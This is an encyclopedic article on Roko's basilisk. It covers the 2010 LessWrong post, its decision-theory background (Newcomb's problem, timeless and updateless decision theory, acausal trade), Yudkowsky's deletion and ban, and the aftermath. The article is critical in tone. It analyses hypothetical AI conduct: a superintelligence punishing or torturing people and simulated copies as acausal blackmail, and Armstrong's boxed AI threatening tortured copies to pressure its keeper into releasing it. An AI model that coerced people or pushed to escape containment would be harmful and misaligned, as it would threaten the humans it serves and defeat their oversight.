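# Roko's basilisk: the 2010 argument about blackmail by a future AI, its deletion and its aftermath

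## The forum and the ideas behind the post

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a benevolent superintelligent AI might one day punish people who knew about the dangers of AI before it existed and gave too little to help. A user called Roko posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 23 July 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years, and the ban made the argument far better known. It was later named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's account merely reading the argument put the reader in danger. Most people who have examined the argument think it fails, but they disagree about why. The easiest objection (an AI gains nothing by punishing people for a past it cannot change) rests on a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and many of his readers had already rejected. Critics of LessWrong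 still cite the ban as proof that its users believed the argument, which several of those users deny.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong was seventeen months old when Roko posted. Yudkowsky had written about rationality since November 2006 at Overcoming Bias, a blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 he moved his essays to LessWrong, where readers could register, post, and vote each other's contributions up or down. The essays, which readers call the Sequences, gave the forum a shared vocabulary, so a user could bring up a puzzle in decision theory or the design of a benevolent AI in a comment and expect strangers to follow.

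LessWrong was also tied to a small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong user's examination of the institute's tax filings, listed it as the forum's founder. The institute's appeal for money two years after Roko's post, *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012), said that the institute maintained LessWrong and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. Yudkowsky was one of those staff. He was also the forum's founder, a moderator who could delete other people's posts, and the inventor of both the decision theory and the plan for a benevolent AI that Roko's post combined. When he removed a post, readers could not easily tell in which of these roles he had acted.

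SIAI's purpose followed from an idea of I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, and would keep doing so until they far surpassed human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and later writers called it the Singularity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

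Part of the money for this came from LessWrong's readers. Early in 2010 SIAI ran a matching appeal in which larger donors promised to double every gift made by 28 February, up to $100,000. In the final week, *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*, a post on the forum, asked for help raising the remaining $11,840, and readers said in the comments how much they were giving. One was giving 22.5 percent of gross income that year. Another, who was paid in Indian rupees, had sent $500, about 3 percent of a year's income after tax, and joked that the money would be well spent on a good massage pillow for Yudkowsky if it brought a benevolent AI forward by a couple of weeks. On 1 March MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) announced that donors had reached the target.

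The institute was small enough that a reader who gave $5,000 covered about one percent of its annual expenses. Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed SIAI staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported expenses of around $500,000 a year and income of $500,000 to $700,000, of which the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000.

The joke about the pillow reflected a belief that many people on the forum held in earnest. The belief had two parts, the first of which concerned survival. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, the institute's researcher Anna Salamon tried to estimate the value of work on AI risk. A reporter for The New Atlantis recorded her inputs as a 7 percent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected, and her answer was about 800 lives saved for each $100 of funding. With 7 billion people at risk, saving eight lives per dollar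 means that each dollar lowers the chance of human extinction by roughly one in a billion. LessWrong users later argued about whether even that small effect was credible.

The second strand was the case for speed. If a benevolent superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, then building it sooner would save people who would otherwise die waiting for it. One LessWrong commenter later estimated the toll at about 100,000 lives a day. At that rate, a two-week delay would mean 1.4 million deaths. Speed can conflict with survival, however, because haste makes it more likely that someone builds an unfriendly AI. SIAI's staff gave priority to the order of arrival, telling Karnofsky that their mission was to ensure that a friendly AI came before an unfriendly one.

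Many readers publicly doubted these ideas. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a call for summer volunteers, described SIAI's work as the most important task in the world and added that one more person might plausibly decide the outcome because so few people worked on it. A commenter asked for a defence of that claim and pointed out that the effects of an action become harder to predict further into the future. Karnofsky accepted much of the institute's reasoning about AI but doubted that it had the right team. He also refused to endorse a project because of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and the SIAI staff in the room agreed with him on that point.

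### Friendly AI, the singleton and coherent extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" as a technical term for an AI that is benevolent by design. On LessWrong, a Friendly AI meant a superintelligent AI that reliably promotes human values. The difficulty was making it do so reliably. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that learns to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

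The first AI to go through an intelligence explosion could become a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to control the world's future. Nobody else could stop a singleton from doing what it had resolved to do, whether to a whole planet or to one person.

That made the AI's goals matter a great deal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky abbreviated this to CEV and explained it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known the facts.

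The same method applies to Fred's morals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but Fred actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. An extrapolated Fred, who is more like the person he wishes to be, would reject the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so he did not mean a majority vote. He also wanted forbidding an outcome to require less agreement than bringing one about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer. He dated this sketch "as of May 2004" because he expected to revise it. Roko's post supposed that a future AI with CEV as its goal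 might punish people.

### Newcomb's problem

The rest of Roko's material came from decision theory, the study of how an ideally rational agent would choose. The puzzle that LessWrong users discussed most was Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a superintelligent Predictor offers a person two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. The person may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the person to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the person to take both. The Predictor has now left, nothing can alter the boxes, and it has been right in all of a thousand earlier games.

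| | Predictor expected box B only | Predictor expected both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, favours taking both boxes. The choice cannot change what is already in box B, so taking both yields $1,000 more whether the box holds the million ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or is empty ($1,000 instead of nothing).

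Under evidential decision theory, CDT's traditional rival, a person should choose the act they would be gladdest to learn they had taken. If the Predictor is right with probability *p*, those who take only box B win *p* × $1,000,000 on average, while those who take both boxes win $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Taking one box therefore wins more on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

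Yudkowsky wanted the million but rejected the evidential rule because it leads to the wrong choice in other cases. His example is a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 percent and 11 percent. Everyone should therefore chew gum. But choosing to chew suggests that one has the gene, so the evidential rule seems to rule out chewing, though some of its defenders dispute this. Yudkowsky was looking for a theory on which an agent chews the gum and also leaves box A alone.

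### The prisoner's dilemma, with a stranger and with a copy

A second puzzle mattered even more to Roko's argument, because it has two choosers in it. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects, and neither sees the other's move first. Take these payoffs, with the row player's sum first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | $10, $10 | $0, $15 |
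| Defect | $15, $0 | $1, $1 |

The case for defecting against a stranger looks simple. If the stranger cooperates, defecting pays $15 instead of $10. If the stranger defects, it pays $1 instead of nothing. If both players reason this way, they get $1 each instead of the $10 each they would have got by cooperating.

If the other player is an exact copy, with the same memories and way of thinking, in an identical room, both will make the same choice. That rules out the two outcomes in which their choices differ. They get $10 each if they cooperate and $1 each if they don't, so cooperation is better.

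A CDT agent still defects. It treats the copy's move as a fact that its own choice cannot influence, just like the contents of box B. If it gives the copy a probability *q* of cooperating, then cooperating is worth 10*q* dollars and defecting is worth 15*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 14*q*, which is larger for every possible *q*. So the agent defects, the copy reasons the same way and defects too, and each gets a dollar. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the agent's assumption that *q* stays fixed while it decides, when the copy is making the same decision.

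### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's replacement was timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if determining the output of every copy or accurate model of its own reasoning. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) introduces the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Someone who sees the Martian display show 56,088 knows what the one on Venus shows long before any signal could cross between them. Neither calculator affects the other, but they agree because both carry out the same computation.

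TDT treats this common answer as a cause in its model of the world. An ordinary causal diagram has a node for each physical event and arrows from causes to effects. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the agent's decision computation, with arrows to every place where that computation runs or where something models it accurately. To assess an option, the agent supposes that the computation outputs that option, follows all the arrows to the possible outcomes, and adds up their values, each weighted by its probability. It then picks the option with the highest total.

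In the game against the copy, arrows run from the node to both rooms. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for $10, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for $1, so a TDT agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs to the agent's action and another to the Predictor's forecast, so the agent takes only box B and gets the million. The gene for throat abscesses does not depend on the agent's computation, so no arrow runs to it, and the agent chews the gum.

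The cryptographer Wei Dai reached a related theory by different reasoning. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines an AI that knows its own source code *S*, receives an input *X* containing everything it remembers and perceives, and must return an output *Y*. Dai asks what would happen in all the programs the AI cares about if *S* returned *Y* when given *X*. Every program that calls *S* would receive *Y*, and so would every program with a logically equivalent part. A program describing a world with a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the AI calls *S* twice, so if *S* returns "cooperate", both players cooperate.

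Dai's theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because its agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes any observation into account. A TDT agent first learns what it can and then chooses an act. The two theories differ on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a trustworthy Predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $100. On tails it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on heads. A person who has already seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads. The forum's wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that followers of CDT and of evidential theory would both refuse at that point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

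Players who are not copies need much more in order to cooperate. Each would earn the most, $15, by defecting while the other cooperates, so each needs a reason to believe that the other will not defect. Both must run TDT, both must know that they do, each must know that the other knows it, and so on. Each must also understand the other's reasoning well enough to see that the other's move depends on its own. If Alice thinks that Bob will cooperate whatever she does, she does better by defecting. If she thinks that Bob has only a vague idea of how she reasons, she cannot assume that his choice depends on hers. Two programs that can read each other's source code might meet these conditions, but two people ordinarily cannot.

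A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2009 post gave an example in which TDT programs don't know whether their opponent runs TDT or CDT and think the two equally likely. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The TDT programs cooperate, because a 50% chance of 5 is worth 2.5 and mutual defection is worth only 1. A CDT program playing against one of them defects and gets 6, while a TDT program in its place would get 5. Yudkowsky replied that the case fell outside the class of problems his claims covered. He added that it was still an open question who acts first when two such agents bargain, and that the TDT programs might respond by defecting against anyone who submitted a CDT player.

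That exchange was typical of the state of the theory when Roko wrote in 2010. TDT had no complete formal statement. Yudkowsky had published a one-line formula and a list of what it left out, including how to draw the diagram when one computation reasons about another in general terms without simulating it exactly. That gap is awkward for any argument about a human thinking about a future AI. Dai had written up his own theory partly because he doubted Yudkowsky would publish soon, and a reader complained in the comments that people were using the name TDT for unpublished material. UDT was also incomplete, since Dai simply assumed a "mathematical intuition" that the AI would use to work out what followed from each possible output. By the end of September 2010, two months after the deletion, readers were discussing Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a sceptical blogger's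 guide to the affair, criticises the paper for describing a theory without constructing it.

More formal treatments came later. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) described TDT's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best results wherever that function is computed. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) restated TDT using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. TDT, UDT and FDT make up the family of logical decision theories.

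Many philosophers remain unpersuaded by these decision theories. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He holds that it is still rational to take both, since that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though nearly everyone who takes only one goes home with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares measure rationality by how well a pattern of behaviour serves the agent who has it, and by that measure the people with the million chose correctly. Both sides agree that those people end up richer, but they disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it can still change or by how agents who choose that way tend to fare.

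### Precommitment and acausal trade

Precommitment means fixing in advance what one will do, even if doing it later brings no gain. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which gives the other driver a strong reason to do so. If the other driver keeps going anyway, the cars crash and throwing away the wheel has gained nothing.

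Precommitment also narrows the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. If a person could irrevocably commit to taking only box B before the Predictor makes its forecast, the commitment would cause the Predictor to put the million there, and Yudkowsky observes that every decision theory recommends making it. The theories disagree only about what someone should do if they made no such commitment in time. A TDT or UDT agent acts as though it had made one, which is why Yudkowsky called needing explicit precommitments a burdensome second-best. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the same behaviour as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, a description that may be easier to accept for people who find the original theories absurd.

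Acausal trade is cooperation for mutual benefit between agents who cannot interact but can predict each other. For example, two civilisations might be too far apart to exchange signals, but each has worked out that the other exists and how it reasons. The foresters want as many trees as possible, anywhere, and the builders want as many cathedrals. The foresters put up a few cathedrals, with little effort, because they predict that the builders will plant trees only if they foresee those cathedrals. The builders plant trees for the matching reason. This outcome corresponds to the $10 cell of the prisoner's dilemma, and it again requires each side to know a great deal about the other. Agents who can predict each other could also make threats this way, and LessWrong already had a model of such blackmail in March 2010, four months before Roko's post.

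## What the post argued

Roko's argument about acausal blackmail developed from a complaint about charity. On 22 July 2010, the day before the post that Yudkowsky deleted, he published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* on LessWrong, an essay about what generous people lose by their generosity. The deleted post was its sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It proposed a way for donors to avoid those losses, and introduced the AI that punishes people in the course of doing so.

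### The altruist's burden

Public choice theory, which uses economics to explain politics, predicts that a small group with a lot at stake in a policy will lobby harder than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Roko thought that serious donors face the same problem. Someone who gives most of their money to an efficient charity helps billions of people by a tiny amount each, and those people do nothing in return. The loss falls on a few friends, partners and children, who notice it and retaliate.

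Roko's evidence for the retaliation was mostly anecdotal. The partner of someone important in the existential-risk movement (people working on threats to humanity's survival) had pressed that person to do less of the work for the sake of the relationship. Roko's own family relations had worsened, and his friends found him weird. He added that believing the world is in grave danger, when only a select group understands this, makes a person feel like a cult member. He also cited psychology experiments in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private. He said these studies counted for only a little.

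The essay was a reply to another user, multifoliaterose, who had argued that donors who choose an efficient charity carefully and give it a large share of their wealth end up happier. Roko answered that most people get the same satisfaction from a small gift and no research. Several commenters thought he had misidentified the problem. They said that families were put off by the strangeness of futurist causes, and that a gift to fight tuberculosis would offend nobody. One recommended the traditional tithe, a tenth of income. Roko accepted that small gifts do little harm. He suspected that the problem would disappear if people who worry about existential risk could limit themselves to spending 5 percent of their spare mental energy on it, but he evidently thought that they could not.

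Another commenter asked whether he had found a way to spend all one's money on getting a friendly AI faster. The reply was to give SIAI 100 percent of one's disposable income. In the second post, the AI punishes people who gave less than that and leaves alone those who gave the full amount.

### The argument in steps

The second post was up on LessWrong for only a few hours, so later discussion has relied on copies. Even a scholarly article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, cites the copy on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that was for years the main public source on the affair. RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes the central passage.

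In the post, Roko raised "the ominous possibility" that, if the Singularity goes well, the resulting singleton will have precommitted to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100 percent of their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would push people to give more, and their money would make a good outcome more likely. Roko thought that an AI with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as its goal might behave this way if it were "an acausal decision-maker", meaning the kind of agent described by timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT).

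The passage is short and leaves a good deal to the reader. Laid out in full, the argument needs seven steps:

1. *If the Singularity goes well, it produces a singleton whose goal is CEV.* Roko states this as a condition. It was SIAI's own plan, and he had no need to defend it to that audience.
2. *The singleton wants its own arrival to have been likelier, or earlier.* Roko states the first half, since he writes of increasing the chances of a good Singularity. RationalWiki's account adds the motive of speed, since people die while they wait for the AI.
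3. *It can precommit to punishing people for what they did before it existed.* Roko says that it may have done so, but the reader must supply the means. An AI that does not yet exist has no steering wheel to throw out of the window. It would have to reason like a UDT agent and punish because that policy looked best beforehand.
4. *Some donors foresee the punishment.* Roko states that a donor could take the possibility into account. He leaves unstated that the donor's expectation must depend on what the AI will really do. If donors would feel the same fear whatever the AI's actual policy was, the AI could skip the punishment and lose nothing.
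5. *The prospect makes them give more.* Roko states this and offers one piece of evidence for it, described below.
6. *By the AI's own values, the extra money is worth the suffering.* Here Roko gives only a hint. He calls the punishment unjust and adds that it is the kind of injustice a utilitarian would accept, utilitarianism being the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare. The reader must supply the claim that humanity's extrapolated wishes would turn out to be utilitarian in this sense, which Yudkowsky denied.
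7. *So the AI punishes those who knew and gave less than everything.* Roko states this conclusion, but only as something that may happen.

Roko's evidence for the fifth step was that someone at SIAI had worried about the threat so much that they had terrible nightmares. He offered this in answer to an objection he expected from readers, that nobody could take such a threat seriously enough to act on it. The nightmares are evidence that the idea could frighten a person who already held the background beliefs. They are weaker evidence that fear would produce the response the argument needs, because a frightened person might give more money, give none, or stop reading about AI.

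Roko was also inconsistent about how many people the AI would punish. He describes a rule that covers everyone who knew of the risks and gave less than 100 percent of their disposable income, but in the same passage he predicts a "living hell" for a significant fraction of the people working to reduce existential risk, "say, the least generous half". The first version would apparently condemn every donor he had heard of, since he had written a day earlier that he knew of no one who had given even 99.5 percent of their disposable income to any charity. Under the second, a donor would be safe by giving more than the median, which would rise as others gave more. Roko did not say which version he meant.

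A comment under *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, apparently by Roko, describes disposable income as what remains after tax, housing, food and a car, and estimates that 5 percent of it is about 2 percent of gross income. At that ratio, someone who gave 100 percent of their disposable income would give about 40 percent of their gross pay and live on the necessities.

### Why readers were supposed to be in more danger

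Three hypothetical people in 2010 give nothing to SIAI. Ann has never heard of risks from AI. Ben thinks the risks are serious, but it has never occurred to him that an AI might punish anyone. Carol has read Roko's post.

A threat can change only the behaviour of people who expect it. The AI would gain nothing by punishing Ann, because its policy could not have influenced her. Roko therefore expected a world of "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem. Carol, by contrast, knows about the punishment and could have given more to avoid it. Roko's rule also condemns Ben, because it applies to everyone who knew about existential risks, but Ben never thought of the threat, so it could not have influenced him either. The logic of incentives supports a narrower rule than the one in the post, limited to people like Carol.

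Roko saw at least part of this. He wrote that a donor might give more to escape punishment, and that the AI would then be "even more likely to want to punish" someone who reasoned that way. Carol's fear makes threatening her worthwhile, and if she responds by giving more, she confirms that threats work on people like her.

A second reason came from TDT, which treats two agents' choices as linked, like those of two copies, if each accurately models the other's reasoning. Roko claimed that people who had thought about his argument could model the AI better, so it would target them in particular. On this view, Carol, unlike Ann and Ben, has a rough model of the AI's reasoning, so the AI can treat her decision as depending on its own. One of the critics' main objections is to the assumption that a human could model the AI well enough.

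Some commenters complained that Roko had put them at greater risk by letting them read the post. In an angry reply, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about such blackmailers in detail, though he later denied ever having believed that an AI with CEV as its goal would torture anyone.

### Living people or copies

The post's central passage describes the world after the Singularity as a hell for a significant fraction of "current existential risk reducers". The plain reading is that this means the people themselves, still alive when the AI arrives. That would not have seemed far-fetched to anyone who expected a Singularity within their own lifetime. The passage doesn't mention copies, although popular versions of the story usually have the AI torturing a simulated copy of someone long dead.

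*Roko's basilisk* gives a different summary of the post, in which the AI might simulate people first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation, so as to influence the original. Any acausal threat involves prediction, because the AI has to know how its victim would respond. The argument needs a punished copy only for people who die before the AI exists. Using a copy also assumes that someone in 2010 should fear the copy's pain as their own. Yudkowsky and many of his readers did believe that an exact copy of a person is that person.

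The passage that states the threat is about living people. On RationalWiki's reading, the simulated copies extend the threat to the dead. Roko did not use the idea that the reader might already be one of the simulations, though readers often attribute it to him. That idea came from an earlier post by someone else.

### The quantum lottery

Roko proposed a way out that cost about as much as a lottery ticket. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Physicists disagree about this interpretation, but it was close to orthodoxy on LessWrong. *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an essay in the forum's archive, calls the other branches an unambiguous consequence of the simplest mathematics that fits the experiments. It also gives reasons to expect duplicates of our world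 even without branching, since in a large enough universe, a region the size of the observable universe should repeat, on average, within about 10^(10^115) light years.

Roko told readers to buy a lottery ticket after firmly precommitting to give all the winnings to AI research. If many worlds is true and the draw depends on a quantum event, the buyer wins in some branch and donates the whole fortune there. According to RationalWiki, this was supposed to count as keeping the buyer's side of the acausal bargain, and to spare the versions who lost. It would also lift the altruist's burden, since in nearly every branch the donor has spent only the price of a ticket and has no large donation to justify to their family. The post combined this with a proposal for acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was doing all this, he answered "sure".

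The trick raises no extra money on average. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. Weighted by the probability of each branch, the average donation is 50 cents, half of what the charity would receive if the buyer gave it the dollar directly. The trick replaces a small gift in every branch with a huge one in a very small share of branches and nothing in the others.

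*splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with a coin toss. In its example, either speeding up AI research or holding it back leads to a 98 percent chance of catastrophe, the other choice is perfectly safe, and nobody can tell which is which. Tossing an ordinary coin to decide gives a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. A quantum coin gives the same chance, but if many worlds is true, both choices are made and one of the two branches is certain to survive. The quantum coin appeals to people who especially want at least one branch to go well. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer it.

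Roko's scheme also requires the AI to give people credit for their policy and ignore the result, because in almost every branch, the AI that eventually arises will look back at a person who bought a losing ticket and gave nothing. Omega does something similar in counterfactual mugging. An AI that reasoned this way might accept the lottery ticket. But it might also notice that a policy of buying tickets brings in less money than one of donating. The purpose of the threat was to bring in more, so it is hard to see why the AI would settle for the ticket.

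### What Roko wanted done

Roko concluded that SIAI should change its plans. *Roko's basilisk* records that in the comments he gave the danger of punishment as a reason to replace CEV, the proposed goal of a Friendly AI, with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" means existential risk).

A commenter had objected that the threat would backfire, because people who learned that SIAI's AI might torture them would be more likely to form a mob and storm the institute's gates than to send it more money. Roko took this as support for his own position. "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," he wrote, and went on to call for the change of goal. But the objection also weakened his fifth step, because the AI has no reason to threaten punishment if the threat turns donors into enemies.

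Roko argued that if people build an AI with CEV as its goal, it may punish those who donated too little. Roko considered that punishment unacceptable and concluded that nobody should build the AI. Many later accounts instead present the post as an appeal for donations. The confusion is understandable, because someone who accepts Roko's claim about punishment but takes it for granted that the AI is coming will conclude that they had better donate.

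But Roko did not oppose the larger project. He was an intern at SIAI when he wrote the post, and he wanted the lottery winners in his plan to give their fortunes to AI research. The post offered two remedies: a lottery ticket for individuals who might face the AI as SIAI then planned it, and a change to the AI's goal, which would have removed the danger for everyone.

The argument combines CEV with an acausal decision theory, and removing either would stop it. Roko proposed changing the AI's goal and keeping the decision theory, a choice that is open to question. An AI that pursued CEV but followed causal decision theory would see the donations of 2010 as beyond its influence and would have no reason to punish anyone over them. Some LessWrong readers have since said that the decision theory was the real source of the trouble. Others have reduced the post to a much older complaint, that utilitarians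 will commit atrocities for the greater good, and on that reading CEV was the right target.

### How likely he thought it was

Roko put few numbers on the threat. When a commenter said that even one in a billion was too high a probability for an AI of this kind, Roko asked why it should be so small. He added that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake, so the gain from each percentage point taken off the risk of extinction could outweigh odds of a billion to one. One percent of 10⁵⁰ lives is 10⁴⁸, and a billionth of that is 10³⁹. But the same calculation would make almost any threat worth considering, however improbable, as long as it might affect humanity's chances of survival. Karnofsky and SIAI's own staff rejected this kind of reasoning the following year.

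Roko accepted his opponent's figure of one in a billion only for the sake of argument. He gave his own estimate in December 2010, when he returned briefly to the forum under a new name. He wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, which had given him the tools to do himself a great deal of potential harm through a moment's carelessness. He said the harm had to be multiplied by a small probability, but "not a very small one", and suggested something like 1 in 500, which is two million times the figure he had argued over in July. The two numbers may not describe exactly the same event, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the second, but he evidently still took the danger seriously five months after the post.

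### Earlier versions of the idea

Roko combined several ideas that were already circulating on LessWrong. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted "The AI in a box boxes you", in which an AI confined to a sealed computer threatens its human keeper, Dave. Unless he presses a button to release it, the AI will create several million perfect copies of him, each in exactly his present situation, and torture them. Dave cannot tell whether he is the original, and if the copies exist, his chance of being the original is less than one in a million. He therefore has a selfish reason to press the button. One reader replied that pressing it would not obviously help a copy, since the AI had never promised to keep the copies running afterwards, while an original who pressed it would have released a dangerous AI.

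The threat in Armstrong's scenario resembles the one in Roko's argument but works differently. Armstrong's AI already exists and states its terms to Dave directly, and its threat works only if Dave suspects that he is a simulation. Roko's AI sends no message, and its victims know that they are living in 2010.

Armstrong's second contribution, "The Blackmail Equation", was closer to Roko's argument. He posted it in March 2010, so LessWrong already had a model of acausal blackmail when Roko wrote. According to RationalWiki, the post set out a consequence of TDT that Yudkowsky had described at an SIAI workshop on decision theory. If so, Yudkowsky had explained acausal blackmail to colleagues at least four months before he deleted Roko's post. Roko added a benevolent AI as the blackmailer and the institute's own donors as the victims.

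He may not have been the first to do even that. *Roko's basilisk* states that people at SIAI were actively discussing something like the idea by July 2010, and that LessWrong's users fell into the habit of blaming Roko for it, but it gives no source for the internal discussion. It also suggests, as a guess, that the idea began as a ploy in the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. The best evidence is Roko's remark about the person with nightmares, which shows that at least one other person at the institute knew of the idea before he published it. Roko was working there too, so he may have heard the idea from that person or told them about it.

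## Why the post was deleted and the topic banned

Yudkowsky began his reply to Roko by quoting the remark about the person with nightmares. He called Roko an idiot. His main warning, in capital letters, was that readers must not think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a reason to carry out the threat. The comment, reproduced on the LessWrong wiki, is the best evidence of what he believed that day.

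Yudkowsky said he removed the post to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. He doubted, though, that anyone foolish enough to dwell on such blackmailers knew enough about them for the threat to work, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself. He advised ignoring all blackmail of this kind. To readers who wondered why he was shouting about what sounded like a "random crazy idea", he explained that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do extremely evil things, and that this called for extreme caution.

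Yudkowsky deleted the post and all its comments within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. In a notice, he wrote that the original version had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify closing the discussion even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to drop the subject, warned that further comments on it would also be deleted, and signed off with "KILLTHREAD", the command for ending a discussion on SL4, an older mailing list about the future of technology.

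### Roko's departure and the years of silence

Yudkowsky banned only the post and its topic, though people often say he banned Roko. Roko left of his own accord after the reprimand and, according to RationalWiki, deleted all his own posts and comments. He returned briefly that December as "Formallyknownasroko", a name unlikely to have helped him evade a ban. It is easy to think Roko was banned, because Yudkowsky had written of "banning this post", and a user's complaint in September 2010 about "Roko's removal" could have referred to either the post or Roko himself.

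For months users called the missing text "the Forbidden Post". They tried to discuss it in riddles, and moderators occasionally removed the comments they found, leaving the words "comment deleted" scattered across pages.

Yudkowsky first discussed the matter at length about two and a half years after the deletion, in a Reddit thread he opened for uncensored discussion of LessWrong. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he tried to rename the idea with an obscenity and repeatedly told opponents that their arguments were flawed without explaining how, apparently because he thought an explanation might be dangerous. He gave a much fuller account on Reddit in 2014.

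By then the ban was weakening. On 21 November 2014 the user FiftyTwo opened a LessWrong thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, about a popular web comic that had mentioned the basilisk that day. Readers left more than 230 comments, many of them openly about the banned topic, and one reader suggested publishing a page on what LessWrong's users "actually think" of the idea. The forum did so in October 2015, when it put an article about the affair on its wiki and formally lifted the ban after a little over five years.

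### The protest of December 2010

The angriest challenge to the ban came less than five months after the deletion, when the user waitingforgodel (2010) announced a campaign of retaliation in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Seven weeks earlier, the user had precommitted to raising existential risk by 0.0001 percent whenever a moderator censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had since deleted something, and by the user's own estimate, the risk rose 20 minutes later.

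The method for carrying out the threat consisted of emails, and perhaps some phone calls, supporting a law that American conservatives would find easy to back. waitingforgodel believed the law would make an unfriendly AI more likely to arrive before a friendly one.

An increase of 0.0001 percent is one chance in a million. Commenters multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6.79 billion, and accused the user of killing 6,790 people on average over a deleted comment. They called this a minimum, since extinction would also prevent future lives. Another commenter thought the calculation was absurd because they estimated that a few emails to a blogger would change the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ at most. That is a billion times less than the user claimed and lowers the average toll to about seven millionths of a life.

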